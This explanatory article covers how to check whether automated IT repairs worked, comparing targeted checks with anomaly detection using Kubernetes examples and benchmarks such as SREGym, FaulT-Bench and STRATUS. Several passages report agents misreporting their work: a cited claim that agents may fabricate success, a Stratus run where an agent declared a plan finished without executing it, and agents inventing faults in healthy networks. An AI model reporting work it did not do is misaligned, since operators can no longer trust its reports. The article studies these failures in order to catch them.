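# Checking whether an automated repair has worked: targeted checks and anomaly detection in IT operations

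## Background: automated repairs and two ways of checking them

In IT operations, a repair (or remediation) is any action meant to end a failure in a running system, such as restarting a program, changing a setting, adding capacity or returning to an earlier release. For a long time, people made these repairs and judged whether they had worked. Automation has since taken over parts of the job, but usually not the repair itself. This automation is called AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations), a term the research firm Gartner introduced in 2016. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers and noted that remediation tools built on deep learning mostly only sorted incidents or recommended a solution.

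Agents built on large language models can go further by reading a system's records, choosing an action and carrying it out. The result then has to be checked. If a failed repair passes the check, users stay without service while operators believe the incident is over. If a successful repair fails the check, the agent may undo it or make more changes to a system that needs none.

Most of the evidence on automated repairs comes from test systems in which researchers cause faults on purpose. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 language-model systems for operations work. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could change a running service. Neither of those two was supported by a controlled comparison in production.

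### Services, telemetry and failures

A large online service usually consists of several components, often called microservices, that call one another over a network. A shop, for example, may have separate components for its catalogue, cart, checkout and payment. Teams can release each component on its own schedule, but failures are harder to trace because a defect in one component often shows up first in another.

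Operators see such a system only through its telemetry, the data it emits about itself. Cheng, Sahoo and colleagues (2023) describe three main kinds in *AI for IT Operations (AIOps) on Cloud Platforms*. Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as processor use or the count of failed requests. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run. Traces follow a single request through all the components it passes through. An alert is a notice that goes out when the data satisfy a rule, such as more than 2% of requests failing for five minutes, and clears when they no longer do.

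A fault is the underlying defect, a symptom is its observable sign, and a failure is the loss of service that users notice. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a new release of a payment component keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, the program pauses increasingly often to clear it, and payment calls slow down. The checkout component then retries its slow calls, which adds traffic and slows everything further. The release is the fault, the rising latency (the time a request takes) is a symptom, and the orders that customers cannot finish are the failure. Restarting the payment program is a mitigation, a repair that ends the harm to users but may leave the cause in place. The restart may bring latency down for a while, but the fault remains. Rolling back the release removes the cause, but Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only once the service meets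 its performance target again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state.

### Pods, probes and controllers

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Its basic unit is the pod, which is one or more containers (packaged programs) that share a network address. Pods are disposable, and Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* calls them "relatively ephemeral". A Deployment specifies how many identical pods should run, and if someone deletes one, a controller creates a replacement, as LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains. A controller is a loop that compares the state someone has declared with the current state and acts to close the gap, which Kubernetes' *Controllers* likens to a thermostat. A "restart" can mean that Kubernetes starts a container again inside its pod, or that a Deployment replaces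 its pods with new ones. Neither kind of restart corrects a mistake in the declared state.

Because pods come and go, other components normally call a Kubernetes Service instead of calling pods directly. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes a Service as a stable virtual address over short-lived pods.

Kubernetes also tests containers with health probes. According to Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, it restarts a container that keeps failing its liveness probe and stops sending traffic to a pod that fails its readiness probe. By default, a probe runs every ten seconds, and three consecutive failures trigger either response. Passing a probe is weak evidence that a container works. An HTTP probe passes on any status code from 200 to 399, and a TCP probe passes if the port is open, even if the container closes the connection immediately.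 A container with no probe counts as passing. HTTP and TCP probes also go to the pod's own address by default, so they bypass the Service that clients use to reach the pod.

### One repair, from alert to verification

That last detail matters for a common mistake, forwarding requests to the wrong port. Kubernetes' *Debug Services* describes three pods that listen on port 9376 and a Service that accepts requests on port 80 and forwards them to the port set in `targetPort`. Suppose the pods run a shop's payment component, and a new release sets `targetPort` to 9367, with two digits swapped. All three pods are running and their probes pass, but every request through the Service goes to a port where nothing is listening.

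The repair starts with detection, when failed calls to the payment component set off an alert. To diagnose the fault, an engineer or an agent sends a request straight to a pod and gets a correct answer, sends another through the Service and gets none, and then compares the port numbers. The action is to set `targetPort` back to 9376. Verification might mean reading the setting back, listing the Service's endpoints (the addresses and ports to which it forwards) and sending a real request through port 80. This step is easy to leave out. Cheng and colleagues divide operations into observing, detecting, engaging (which includes diagnosis) and acting, with no separate stage for checking whether the action worked.

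Kubernetes would not have made this repair by itself. Its controllers work to keep the cluster in its declared state, and here the declared state is wrong. Restarting the pods would not have helped either, because the new pods would still listen on port 9376 and the Service would still forward to port 9367.

### Five meanings of "it worked"

Someone who reports that the port repair worked could be making any of five claims, and each can be true while the next is false.

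| Claim | In the port example | How the next claim can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The command completed | The command to change the port returns no error | The agent edited a Service of the same name in another namespace (a separate area of the cluster), so the payment Service still forwards to 9367 |
| The setting changed | The payment Service now shows 9376 | The release also misspelt the label by which the Service finds its pods. It has no endpoints, and calls still fail |
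| The symptom went away | The count of failed payment calls drops to zero and the alert clears | Checkout has a circuit breaker, a mechanism that stops calls to a component after repeated errors. No calls means no failed calls, and customers still cannot pay |
| Users are served again | Customers complete their payments | The wrong number is still in the file from which the team builds each release, and the next release brings it back |
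| The cause is gone for good | The file is correct, and a test blocks any release in which the ports disagree | |

Zhao and colleagues warn, about the top of this table, that a successful response from an API (the interface through which an agent sends its commands) does not show that the service recovered. An error can also arise earlier, when an agent's report doesn't match what it did. Steinder and Franke point out that ordinary programs report their status faithfully, whereas a capable agent under pressure may fabricate success.

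The reverse inference doesn't hold either. Customers may be paying again even though the agent's command did nothing, because a colleague had already corrected the port. Which claim matters depends on the purpose. In the middle of the night, restoring payments is a success even if the file is still wrong, but a team that closes the incident on that basis will probably see it again.

### Anomaly detection and targeted checks

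There are two main ways to check whether a repair has worked. Anomaly detection is an open-ended search for behaviour that departs from a learned or fixed baseline, and finding nothing unusual after a repair is treated as the sign of success. A targeted check uses a test defined in advance to see whether the particular condition that the repair was meant to change has changed as intended.

The great advantage of anomaly detection is that it needs no diagnosis, so it can find damage that nobody thought to look for, such as a second component that the repair broke. It might even expose the circuit-breaker case in the table, since a payment component with no traffic at noon is unusual. But unusual data doesn't always mean that something is broken. Cheng and colleagues describe daily and weekly cycles, intermittent spikes and noise in metrics, and Zhang and colleagues add that data points often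 go missing in transmission or storage when nothing is wrong with the system. The repair itself can also cause unusual data. Delayed orders may arrive in a burst once payments resume. A rollback may change the format of the logs along with the software version, and Zhao and colleagues warn that such a change can look like a change in the system's behaviour.

A check produces a false rejection if it fails although the repair has worked, and a false acceptance if it passes although the repair has not worked. Anomaly detection produces false acceptances when the remaining fault does not show up in the monitored data, or when a failure has lasted so long that the baseline now includes it.

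A targeted check on the port avoids most of these problems. It reads `targetPort`, finds 9376 and passes, regardless of traffic. But the check is only as good as the condition it tests. With the misspelt label from the table, the port setting is correct but the payment component is still unreachable, so the pass is a false acceptance. A wrong diagnosis is worse, because the check may then confirm a change that had nothing to do with the failure.

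One remedy is an outcome check, which tests the service users receive instead of a setting, for example by sending a test payment through the service or requiring an error rate below some limit. An outcome check is still targeted, because someone states the condition beforehand, but it covers the fourth claim in the table and not just the second. It can also reject a repair that worked, for example if the test payment fails because the card company's own system is down. Someone must also decide how long the condition must hold before the repair is accepted. The SREGym benchmark makes it possible to compare how often the two methods err on the same failures.

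Both differ from the checks that come before an action. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to undo a change after latency has risen. The action must first pass policy checks, which establish whether the rules permit it, and checks on invariants, which are properties the system must never lose. Zhao and colleagues add a dry run where possible, an analysis of which other components depend on the target, and approval in proportion to the risk. For the payment Service, such checks can establish that the agent may edit it and that 9376 is a legal port number, but 9367 is also legal, so they cannot establish which port is the right one. They limit the harm an action can do, but they cannot show that it helped, because it has not happened yet. Bilal and colleagues put a canary rollout next, in which a change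 first reaches a small share of the traffic and can be rolled back automatically. That step is already part of verification.

### Why a correct diagnosis is not enough

There is good evidence from the R2Act benchmark that a repair needs checking even when the diagnosis is right. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) built R2Act from 302 injected faults of eight kinds in Online Boutique, a demonstration shop running on Kubernetes. For each fault they recorded the telemetry, the true cause and lists of valid and invalid repairs. They then scored language models and older methods on both the cause each named and the repair each chose.

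The five language models that could use retrieved material diagnosed faults best, naming the faulty component in 91.4 to 99.7% of cases. When they correctly identified both the component and the type of fault, 39.5 to 62.0% of the repairs they chose were still invalid, depending on the model. Without retrieval, 59.1 to 75.3% were invalid.

The five models rarely failed because they couldn't find the right component. Of their invalid plans, 67.9% named the wrong operation, 29.7% were incomplete or badly formed, and only 1.3% had the right operation but the wrong target. Faults in DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses, were the extreme case. The models located them 88 to 100% of the time but never produced a valid repair. Restarting the affected component, one of the errors that Qi and colleagues describe, doesn't fix the broken name lookup, much as restarting the payment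 pods doesn't correct the wrong port. For an overloaded processor, where the right repair is the routine step of adding copies of the component, all five models chose a valid repair every time.

These percentages measure disagreement with a list of accepted repairs, which is not quite the same as failure to recover. Some DNS plans, for instance, failed because they did not name the dependency to repair. A fixed table of rules given the true component and fault type still chose an invalid repair in 40.1% of cases, so part of the gap comes from details that the list requires but a diagnosis of component and fault type does not include.

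Qi and colleagues did run the plans from one model, Qwen, on a live cluster, injecting each fault again and checking the shop's health within 75 seconds. Of the 302 plans, 146 were on the accepted list, and all 146 restored health. But a recovery counted only if the plan was on the list, so the replay can reveal listed plans that fail but not unlisted plans that work.

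## SREGym: the two methods compared on the same failures

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for agents that diagnose and repair failures in running software. Each of its 90 problems puts a defect into a live application on Kubernetes while simulated users keep sending requests. The applications include a social network, a hotel reservation site and a shop. In one problem, similar to the port mistake in the payment example, a component of the social network gets the wrong network port, and requests that depend on it fail.

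Clark and colleagues inject defects that an agent can correct, ranging from wrong settings and buggy code to failing disks. Some earlier benchmarks instead used tools that killed programs or dropped network packets, so the only real repair was to switch the tool off. Clark and colleagues also add noise, meaning brief disturbances that are unrelated to the defect and pass by themselves, such as the restart of another pod.

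An agent makes two submissions per problem. It first describes the cause, and a language model grades this description against a checklist. It then changes the cluster and reports that it has finished. That report triggers the oracle, the procedure that decides whether the repair counts as successful. Each problem has its own oracle, which tests whether the injected fault is gone and whether the system is healthy again, using evidence such as the share of user requests that succeed and the state of the programs in the cluster. The oracle therefore combines a targeted check on the defect with an outcome check. As described, this is stricter than mitigation in the ordinary sense, because an agent that restores service by working around the defect could still fail.

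Clark and colleagues used the oracle to grade agents but did not run an anomaly detector on the same repairs, so there are no measured scores for comparing the two methods. However, they describe the faults and noise in enough detail to work out where each method would go wrong.

### How an anomaly detector decides

The simplest anomaly detector is a threshold on one metric, as in an ordinary alert rule. Cheng and colleagues point out that a badly placed threshold produces either many false alarms or many missed problems, and that it only catches problems that push that metric past the threshold. A fixed threshold also works badly for a metric whose normal level changes with the time of day.

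A forecasting detector gets around this by predicting each value from earlier ones. The difference between the measured value x and the forecast x̂ is the residual, and the detector raises an alarm when the residual is large compared with its usual size:

|x − x̂| > k · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the residuals in normal operation, and k sets the sensitivity. Suppose the forecast for noon is 1,000 payments a minute and σ is 40. With k = 3, any count below 880 or above 1,120 raises an alarm. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, about 0.3% of readings from a healthy system fall outside these limits by chance. With k = 2.6, the limits are narrower and about 1% do.

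Cheng and colleagues describe several related methods. Some detectors learn to reconstruct normal data and raise an alarm when they reconstruct new data badly. Others measure how far a reading lies from clusters of earlier readings. All of them score how far new data is from past behaviour.

A repair often changes what is normal, which can mislead an anomaly detector. Cheng and colleagues give the example of an application that gets more machines. Its processor use drops, and a detector that uses only this metric may flag the drop although nothing is wrong. Some newer methods model how a metric depends on its environment and could in principle allow for the change.

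It is also hard to know how good a detector is. Labelled anomalies are scarce, because experts have to pick them out by hand and there is no agreed definition of what counts as an anomaly. Most detectors therefore learn without labels. Without labels, an operator can count and investigate the alarms a detector raised, but has little means of counting the anomalies it missed.

### How a targeted check is written

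*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) shows one way to write targeted checks. Its framework injects faults into a Kubernetes cluster and scores an agent's response. Each fault has a file that lists `fixed_when` conditions, which must hold if the repair worked, and `regressed_when` conditions, which indicate that something else has broken. The framework evaluates these conditions by querying Kubernetes or Prometheus, a program that stores metrics. A condition can also include a `sustained_for_s` value, the number of seconds it must hold without interruption.

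For the payment Service with the wrong port, the file might contain something like this:

| Field | Condition | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| `fixed_when` | The payment Service forwards to port 9376 | The agent changed a different Service |
| `fixed_when`, with `sustained_for_s` set to 120 | At least 99% of payment calls succeed, and there are at least 50 calls a minute | The port is right but customers still cannot pay, or payments recover only for a moment |
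| `regressed_when` | More than 2% of requests to the cart or catalogue fail | The repair broke a neighbouring component |

The minimum of 50 calls accounts for the circuit breaker from the earlier example. The last row is a plain threshold, like the simplest anomaly detector. It belongs to a targeted check because someone chose it for this repair, reasoning that a change to the payment Service might affect those two components. An anomaly detector applies its rule to every metric it receives, whatever the repair was.

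Conditions written this way can pass without being checked. In the framework of Odmark and colleagues, a setting called `skip_if_unevaluable` counts a condition as passed if the system that holds the data cannot be reached. This is convenient on a small test cluster without Prometheus but dangerous for verifying repairs, because a failure may take the monitoring down too. One SREGym problem combines a wrong port that breaks user requests with a scheduling mistake that keeps a monitoring component from starting. If that component were the metrics store, a check with this setting would pass without reading any data. A condition that nobody can evaluate should count as unknown, and an unknown result shouldn't close an incident.

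This framework's overall score gives 0.2 for detecting the fault, 0.3 for diagnosing it, 0.3 for meeting all the `fixed_when` conditions at the end and 0.2 for never triggering a `regressed_when` condition. An agent that detects and diagnoses the fault correctly but then does nothing can score 0.7, so only the `fixed_when` result shows whether the repair worked.

### A retry storm that outlasts its trigger

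In one SREGym problem, the components of the hotel reservation site stop waiting for a reply after 50 milliseconds and retry the call up to 30 times. Clark and colleagues send the site 3,000 requests a second and then briefly put its processors under stress. Calls that used to finish in time now take too long, so the components send them again, and the repeated calls slow the site further.

The site doesn't recover when the stress ends because retries keep it overloaded. In the worst case, each request turns into 31 calls, so 3,000 requests a second become 93,000 calls a second. As a rough illustration, suppose the slowest component can handle 5,000 calls a second. It had plenty of spare capacity before the stress. Afterwards, it is back to its full capacity but receives up to 93,000 calls a second. Most of its answers arrive after the callers have given up, and the callers keep retrying.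 Engineers call a failure metastable when it sustains itself after its trigger has passed.

A targeted check on the trigger gets this wrong. If it tests whether the processor stress has ended, it passes before anyone has repaired anything. If it tests the retry settings, it passes as soon as the agent saves the new values, while guests still cannot book a room. Clark and colleagues, who also call these settings a trigger, explain that correcting them does not by itself clear the symptoms. By their account, a full repair also lifts a limit on processor or memory use that had left the system without spare capacity, and restarts the application. Some agents restored service by correcting the settings and restarting the affected components, but they almost never discovered the limit.

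Anomaly detection does better here than a check on the trigger. Latency and failed bookings are far from their forecasts, so the alarms continue until the storm ends or becomes part of the baseline. An outcome check that requires, say, 99% of bookings to succeed would also reject the repair.

But both of these would miss the mistake if the agent restarted the site and left the retry settings alone. The backlog would clear and bookings would succeed again, so the metrics would look normal and the outcome check would pass, yet the next burst of stress could start the same storm. A check on the retry settings would catch this. It therefore makes sense for SREGym's oracle to test both the fault and the health of the system, since each test catches a failed repair that the other misses.

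It's less clear how long SREGym's oracle observes the system. Clark and colleagues write that a metastable failure calls for "an oracle that keeps observing the system" to tell recovery from relapse, and that SREGym schedules its oracle's probes in the same program as its faults and noise. But they give no duration when they describe the oracle itself. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) compared the published descriptions of about a dozen benchmarks and found no observation window described for SREGym's oracle, only that simulated traffic continues during the check. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because Fu and colleagues use the same mark for a feature that is absent and one that a paper doesn't mention. The cautious reading is that a success in SREGym shows the system was healthy when the oracle checked it, but not whether it stayed healthy.

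A related SREGym problem shows how a wrong diagnosis can make a targeted check worthless. A bad setting forces programs to clear their memory far too often, in a part of the cluster that has little capacity to spare. In one run, the agent noticed a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two components and concluded that a network rule was delaying traffic by 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed, but the agent proposed repairs to it and never restarted the programs. A check based on this diagnosis would test whether the rule is absent, so it would always pass. An outcome check on response times would not depend on the diagnosis.

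### A good repair in a noisy system

Noise causes the opposite error. In the runs with noise, Clark and colleagues started two disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes. At least one was active 40% to 80% of the time, depending on how much they overlapped.

Suppose an agent correctly repairs the port in the social network, and a minute later an unrelated pod restarts. A detector that covers the whole cluster may well raise an alarm, since a restart departs from normal behaviour. Using that alarm to judge the repair would produce a false rejection. A check on the port still passes, and so does an outcome check on user requests if its limit allows for the few requests that fail because of the restart.

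A false rejection can do damage when the response is automatic. The framework of Odmark and colleagues includes a controller that saves the state of the cluster before an agent's change, monitors the service's performance for a short time afterwards and reverses the change if performance gets worse. After two reversals on the same fault, a further attempt has to wait for a person. The controller does not diagnose why performance got worse, so if unrelated noise slowed the service during the monitoring period, it could reverse a working repair and bring back the original fault.

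Noise affects targeted checks too. A condition that must hold for 120 seconds without interruption will fail if dropped packets briefly push the success rate below its limit, even though the repair is sound. A stricter limit or a longer window rejects more bad repairs but also makes this kind of false rejection more likely.

The agents in SREGym made a similar mistake when diagnosing. Clark and colleagues found that all of them tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for. In one problem, a shop's customer-facing component had lost a setting it needed to send requests. Stratus and Claude Code never inspected that component in any run. Stratus blamed a low memory limit on a different component, while Claude Code blamed the tracing system. Raising the memory limit did not fix the shop. A targeted check on the memory limit would still have passed, but it would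 have tested the wrong condition, one found through an open-ended search for anything unusual.

Anomaly detection is still useful after a repair for finding damage that no `regressed_when` condition covers, because agents change systems in many ways. In SREGym, deletions made up 5 to 11% of the commands agents used to change the cluster. About a fifth of the cluster-changing commands from OpenAI's Codex started temporary containers, mostly to test the network. An agent might delete something that another team relies on, or leave test containers running until a machine runs short of memory. Nobody would have written a condition for that component on that machine, but a detector on memory use could detect the shortage.

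According to the comparison by Fu and colleagues, SREGym's published description does not mention a check for damage outside the scope of the repair. Its test of system health will catch some of this damage, such as a second component that stops responding to users, but could miss subtler damage. The obvious arrangement is to use the targeted check to determine whether the repair worked and to have a person or another agent investigate the anomalies, without automatically undoing the repair.

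### How often the repairs worked

Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model on all 90 problems, three times each, with and without noise. Stratus is an agent built for operations work, while Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents. The table lists results without noise first, then with noise.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Successful mitigation after a wrong diagnosis |
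|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 61.5% / 44.3% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 21.7% / 24.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 54.1% / 60.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 34.6% / 39.1% |

Mitigation succeeded in 40.4 to 78.5% of runs. Newer models have appeared since, so the pattern probably matters more than the exact rates. The rates also depend heavily on the kind of failure. On the 34 problems from older benchmarks, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 83.3% of the time without noise. On the 13 problems of kinds found only in SREGym, such as disk errors and metastable failures, it succeeded 59.0% of the time, and Codex fell from 66.7% to 41.0%. Claude Code did about equally well on both groups. However, each of the 13 problems accounts for almost eight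 percentage points of the success rate on that group.

Noise made every combination worse at diagnosis, by 2 to 11 points. On mitigation, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 17 points, while the other three combinations rose or fell by less than 2 points, which is well within chance for 270 runs. Clark and colleagues report that Stratus with this model often ran out of time when there was noise. After a wrong diagnosis, it averaged 3.8 repair attempts without noise but only 1.6 with it. If agents recover from a wrong diagnosis by trying again, then noise does much of its harm by leaving them less time to do so.

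The last column shows that 22 to 62% of repairs succeeded even when the diagnosis was wrong. Clark and colleagues saw some agents recognise a familiar symptom and apply a standard remedy that happened to work, and others notice that the failure was still there, revise their explanation and try again. The success rate was 25 to 46 percentage points lower after a wrong diagnosis than after a correct one, which Clark and colleagues take as a sign that diagnosis helps. But part of that gap could reflect difficulty, since both diagnosis and repair are likely to fail on a hard problem.

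In production, an agent would often have to write its own targeted check, and a check based on a wrong diagnosis would test the wrong condition. By the rates in the table, 16 to 36% of successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Even after a correct diagnosis, 11 to 32% of repairs failed.

SREGym's oracle avoids this problem because its designers know which fault they injected. Operators facing a real incident don't know the fault in advance. They can still write a good outcome check, since they know what the service is supposed to do, but their check on the fault is only as reliable as the diagnosis. Clark and colleagues also note that their largest application has 40 components, compared with thousands at some large companies, and that their noise is simpler than noise in production. So even if an agent passed every check by SREGym's oracle, that would not show how well its repairs,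 or its own checks, would work in production.

### What an alarm is worth after a repair

The failure rates in SREGym also help estimate how likely it is, in general, that something is wrong when a check raises an alarm. This probability depends on how good the check is and on how common faults are among the cases it examines.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a test catches 90% of faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy cases. It runs continuously on a service, and 0.1% of the time windows it examines contain a fault. Out of 100,000 windows, 100 contain a fault, and the test catches 90 of them. It also raises false alarms in 5% of the 99,900 healthy windows, or 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, which is about 1.8%.

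If the same test is run only after repairs by Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best combination in SREGym, about 83% of its alarms are correct. Without noise, 21.5% of this combination's repairs failed, which would be 215 out of 1,000. The test would catch about 194 of those failures and give about 39 false alarms on the 785 repairs that worked.

In general, if p is the share of cases with a fault, s the share of faults that the test catches and f the share of healthy cases that raise a false alarm, then the probability that an alarm is correct is

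p · s / (p · s + (1 − p) · f)

Both calculations use the same test, so the improvement from 1.8% to 83% comes entirely from the base rate, p. To get the same improvement in continuous use, a better test would have to cut false alarms from 5% to about 0.02%. An anomaly detector would also benefit from the higher base rate, as long as its output is used only after repairs. If a vendor reports that 83% of a verifier's alarms are correct, the figure may therefore reflect how often the repairs fail more than how good the verifier is.

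The base rate affects passes too, but in the other direction:

| | Continuous monitoring | After repairs by the best combination | After repairs by the weakest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a fault | 0.1% | 21.5% | 59.6% |
| Alarms that are correct | 1.8% | 83% | 96% |
| Passes that hide a fault | 0.01% | 2.8% | 13% |

The weakest combination is Stratus with Kimi K2.5, again without noise. Because most of its repairs failed, nearly every alarm is correct, but about one pass in eight is a false acceptance. A passed check is weaker evidence that a repair worked when the agent is less reliable.

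The calculation assumes that the test performs equally well in both situations, which favors anomaly detection. A repair itself produces unusual data, so a detector's false-alarm rate is probably higher just afterwards than in ordinary operation. A targeted check on a setting avoids this problem, but it may catch far fewer than 90% of failed repairs, because many of them leave the service broken even though the setting is correct, as in the retry storm.

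### Two hundred metrics at once

Another disadvantage of a detector that covers a whole system is that false alarms become more likely as it monitors more metrics. Suppose it monitors 200 metrics, and each gives a false alarm 1% of the time. If they are independent, the probability that none gives a false alarm is 0.99^200, or about 13%. So when nothing is wrong, at least one metric still gives a false alarm about 87% of the time.

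If any alarm is enough to reject a repair, this detector is nearly worthless. It rejects 87% of the repairs that worked. If 21.5% of repairs fail and the detector catches all of them, only 24% of its rejections are correct, compared with 21.5% for rejecting repairs at random.

Real metrics aren't independent. A busy machine may affect the latency, queue length and processor use of several components at once, so false alarms tend to arrive in groups. This makes the probability of at least one false alarm lower than it would be if the metrics were independent. If all 200 metrics rose and fell exactly together, the probability would be 1%. The true figure for a given system lies between these two extremes and has to be measured.

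An operator can also make the detector on each metric less sensitive. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% across 200 independent metrics, each metric can raise a false alarm only about 0.03% of the time, so k in the forecasting detector must rise from 2.6 to about 3.7. In the example with a σ of 40 payments a minute, this increases the smallest drop that raises an alarm from 104 payments a minute to 148. If a failed repair leaves the shop 120 payments a minute below normal, the less sensitive detector will usually miss it. Cheng and colleagues describe detectors that evaluate many metrics jointly and can use the relationships between them, but reducing false alarms in these detectors also increases misses.

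A targeted check has far fewer chances than an anomaly detector to reject a good repair. With three independent conditions that each fail wrongly 1% of the time, it rejects about 3% of good repairs. This advantage shrinks as people add conditions. A team that adds a `regressed_when` rule after every incident will eventually have 200 rules and a false alarm rate like an anomaly detector's.

### Agents that find faults in healthy networks

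These calculations assume a 5% false-alarm rate. Some evidence suggests that the rate can be much higher for language-model agents that investigate a system freely. In *FaulT-Bench*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) gave three agents trouble tickets about emulated computer networks. In 72 of the 200 scenarios, the ticket was mistaken and the correct answer was that the network was healthy.

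The agents nevertheless reported a fault in 24% (SADE), 16% (ReAct) and 11% (Claude Code) of the runs in which they gave an answer. SADE, which did worst, is a specialised troubleshooting agent with built-in playbooks for different families of faults. Claude Code used the same underlying model without the playbooks. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the playbooks gave SADE more grounds for reporting a fault.

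The records of the runs show that the agents usually disproved the problem described in the ticket, but then kept looking until they found a harmless peculiarity of the network and presented it as the cause. Poor investigation was therefore not the main reason for these wrong diagnoses. According to Tseng and colleagues, the agents lacked a criterion for concluding that there was no fault. A targeted check supplies one, because the agent can stop searching once the check's conditions hold.

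The wording of the tickets provides more direct evidence for this. Tseng and colleagues rewrote each mistaken ticket in several styles while leaving the network unchanged. Two of the versions differed only in whether they included details an agent could look up, such as addresses and device names. On average, the agents reported a nonexistent fault in 35% of answered runs with those details and 47% without them. For Claude Code, the figure rose from 51% to 74%, but it failed to answer in nearly half of these runs, so its percentages rest on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set. Replacing a hesitant tone with a confident one had a much smaller effect, lowering the average from 31% to 28%. A vague complaint left the agents with an open-ended search instead of a specific claim they could test and reject.

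If false alarms occurred at these rates of 11 to 24% after repairs, and the other assumptions stayed the same, only 51 to 69% of alarms would be correct instead of 83%. This estimate is rough because the two settings differ. Each ticket told the agents that something was broken, which may have encouraged them to find a fault. An agent checking a repair has usually just been told, or has itself decided, that the problem is solved, which could make it too quick to accept the repair.

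## STRATUS on ITBench: cleared alerts and repairs that were only restarts

Stratus, the operations agent from the SREGym comparison, uses fixed checks to decide whether to stop after a repair. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as four cooperating agents. One detects failures, one diagnoses them, one carries out repairs and one undoes repairs that made things worse. The first three rely on a language model, while the fourth mechanically reverses recorded changes.

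Stratus's detection results also suggest why the agent's own impression would be a poor substitute for fixed checks. Using GPT-4o, it correctly answered 29 of 32 detection problems (90.6%) from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that injects faults into live applications. The three it got wrong were the three labelled "noop", which contain no fault. A program that always reported a fault would have got the same score. Three problems are very few, but Tseng and colleagues found the same error in agents investigating healthy networks.

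### Three weak checks

After each repair attempt, Stratus checks whether the alert that reported the failure has cleared, whether user requests succeed, and whether components such as pods and storage volumes are healthy. It stops only if all three checks pass. Chen and colleagues call each check a weak oracle because it covers only part of the system's health.

In one run, a component was starting the wrong program. Its containers didn't crash, so every pod looked healthy. But when Stratus sent 117 test requests over ten seconds, 115 of them failed. The agent resumed the repair, found the wrong program and corrected it. In the next round of checks, all 120 requests succeeded.

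In another run, the checks showed that an agent had not repaired anything. A hotel reservation site had lost the setting that tells Kubernetes how to provide disks for its databases. The agent diagnosed a fault in the connection between two components, wrote a four-step plan and reported that it was finished without carrying out any of the steps. Stratus waited 15 seconds and sent 117 requests, all of which failed. The agent then investigated further and found that a database could not start because it had no disk.

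Requiring all three checks to pass makes a false acceptance less likely. If each check misses 30% of failed repairs and the misses are independent, all three miss the same failed repair only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). However, false rejections become more likely, because each added check can also reject a good repair.

In practice, the misses won't be independent. If 10% of failed repairs are of a kind that none of the three checks can detect, at least 10% get through, however well the checks catch the rest. Restarting a program that leaks memory is a likely example. The alert clears, pods are healthy and requests succeed until the memory fills up again an hour later. Waiting fifteen seconds and sending ten seconds of test traffic would not reveal this.

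### The undo rule

Stratus has a separate rule for deciding whether to keep a change. The rule compares the severity of the system's problems before and after the change, where the severity μ of a state s is

μ(s) = w₁ · |A| + w₂ · |V| + w₃ · |L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of violated service-level agreements (commitments to customers, such as a maximum response time), and |L| is the number of unhealthy nodes (machines in the cluster). The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ can be any positive numbers. If the whole system is down, its severity is infinite.

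Stratus treats each attempted repair, a sequence of at most 20 commands, as a single transaction. It records the current state as a checkpoint, runs the commands, and measures the severity again. If the severity has not risen, Stratus commits (keeps) the change. Otherwise, it restores the checkpoint.

In one of the paper's examples, the severity starts at 15. The agent shuts down all copies of a program, switches the program to a faulty version and starts three copies again. The severity rises to 24 along the way and ends at 30. Because 30 is higher than 15, Stratus undoes all three steps, and the severity returns to 15. Stratus compares only the first and last values because a good repair can make things worse for a while. For instance, replacing a program may require stopping it first.

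Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression. It promises that the severity never exceeds b, its value when Stratus first detected the failure, in any state that the other agents can see. The proof is by induction:

1. At the start, the severity is b, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose that the claim holds for the current state. If an agent only reads data, the state doesn't change, so the severity stays at or below b.
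3. If Stratus commits a repair, the new severity is no higher than the previous one, which was at most b.
4. If Stratus undoes a repair, it returns to the previous state exactly, and the severity there was at most b.

Every step leads to a state that satisfies the claim, so the severity can never exceed b.

### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on three assumptions. The first is that only one agent at a time can change the system. Stratus enforces this with a lock and restricts the detection and diagnosis agents to read-only commands.

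The second assumption is that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly. Stratus keeps a stack of the changes it has made and reverses them starting with the latest. It refuses some commands that it cannot reverse, such as deleting a namespace, and replaces others with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

The third assumption is the limit of 20 commands. The inequality in the proof doesn't depend on the exact number, but the limit matters to customers. In the example, the severities of 24 and 30 are hidden only from the other agents, so anyone using the service at that moment still experiences them. The limit counts commands, not minutes, so a slow command can still prolong the disruption.

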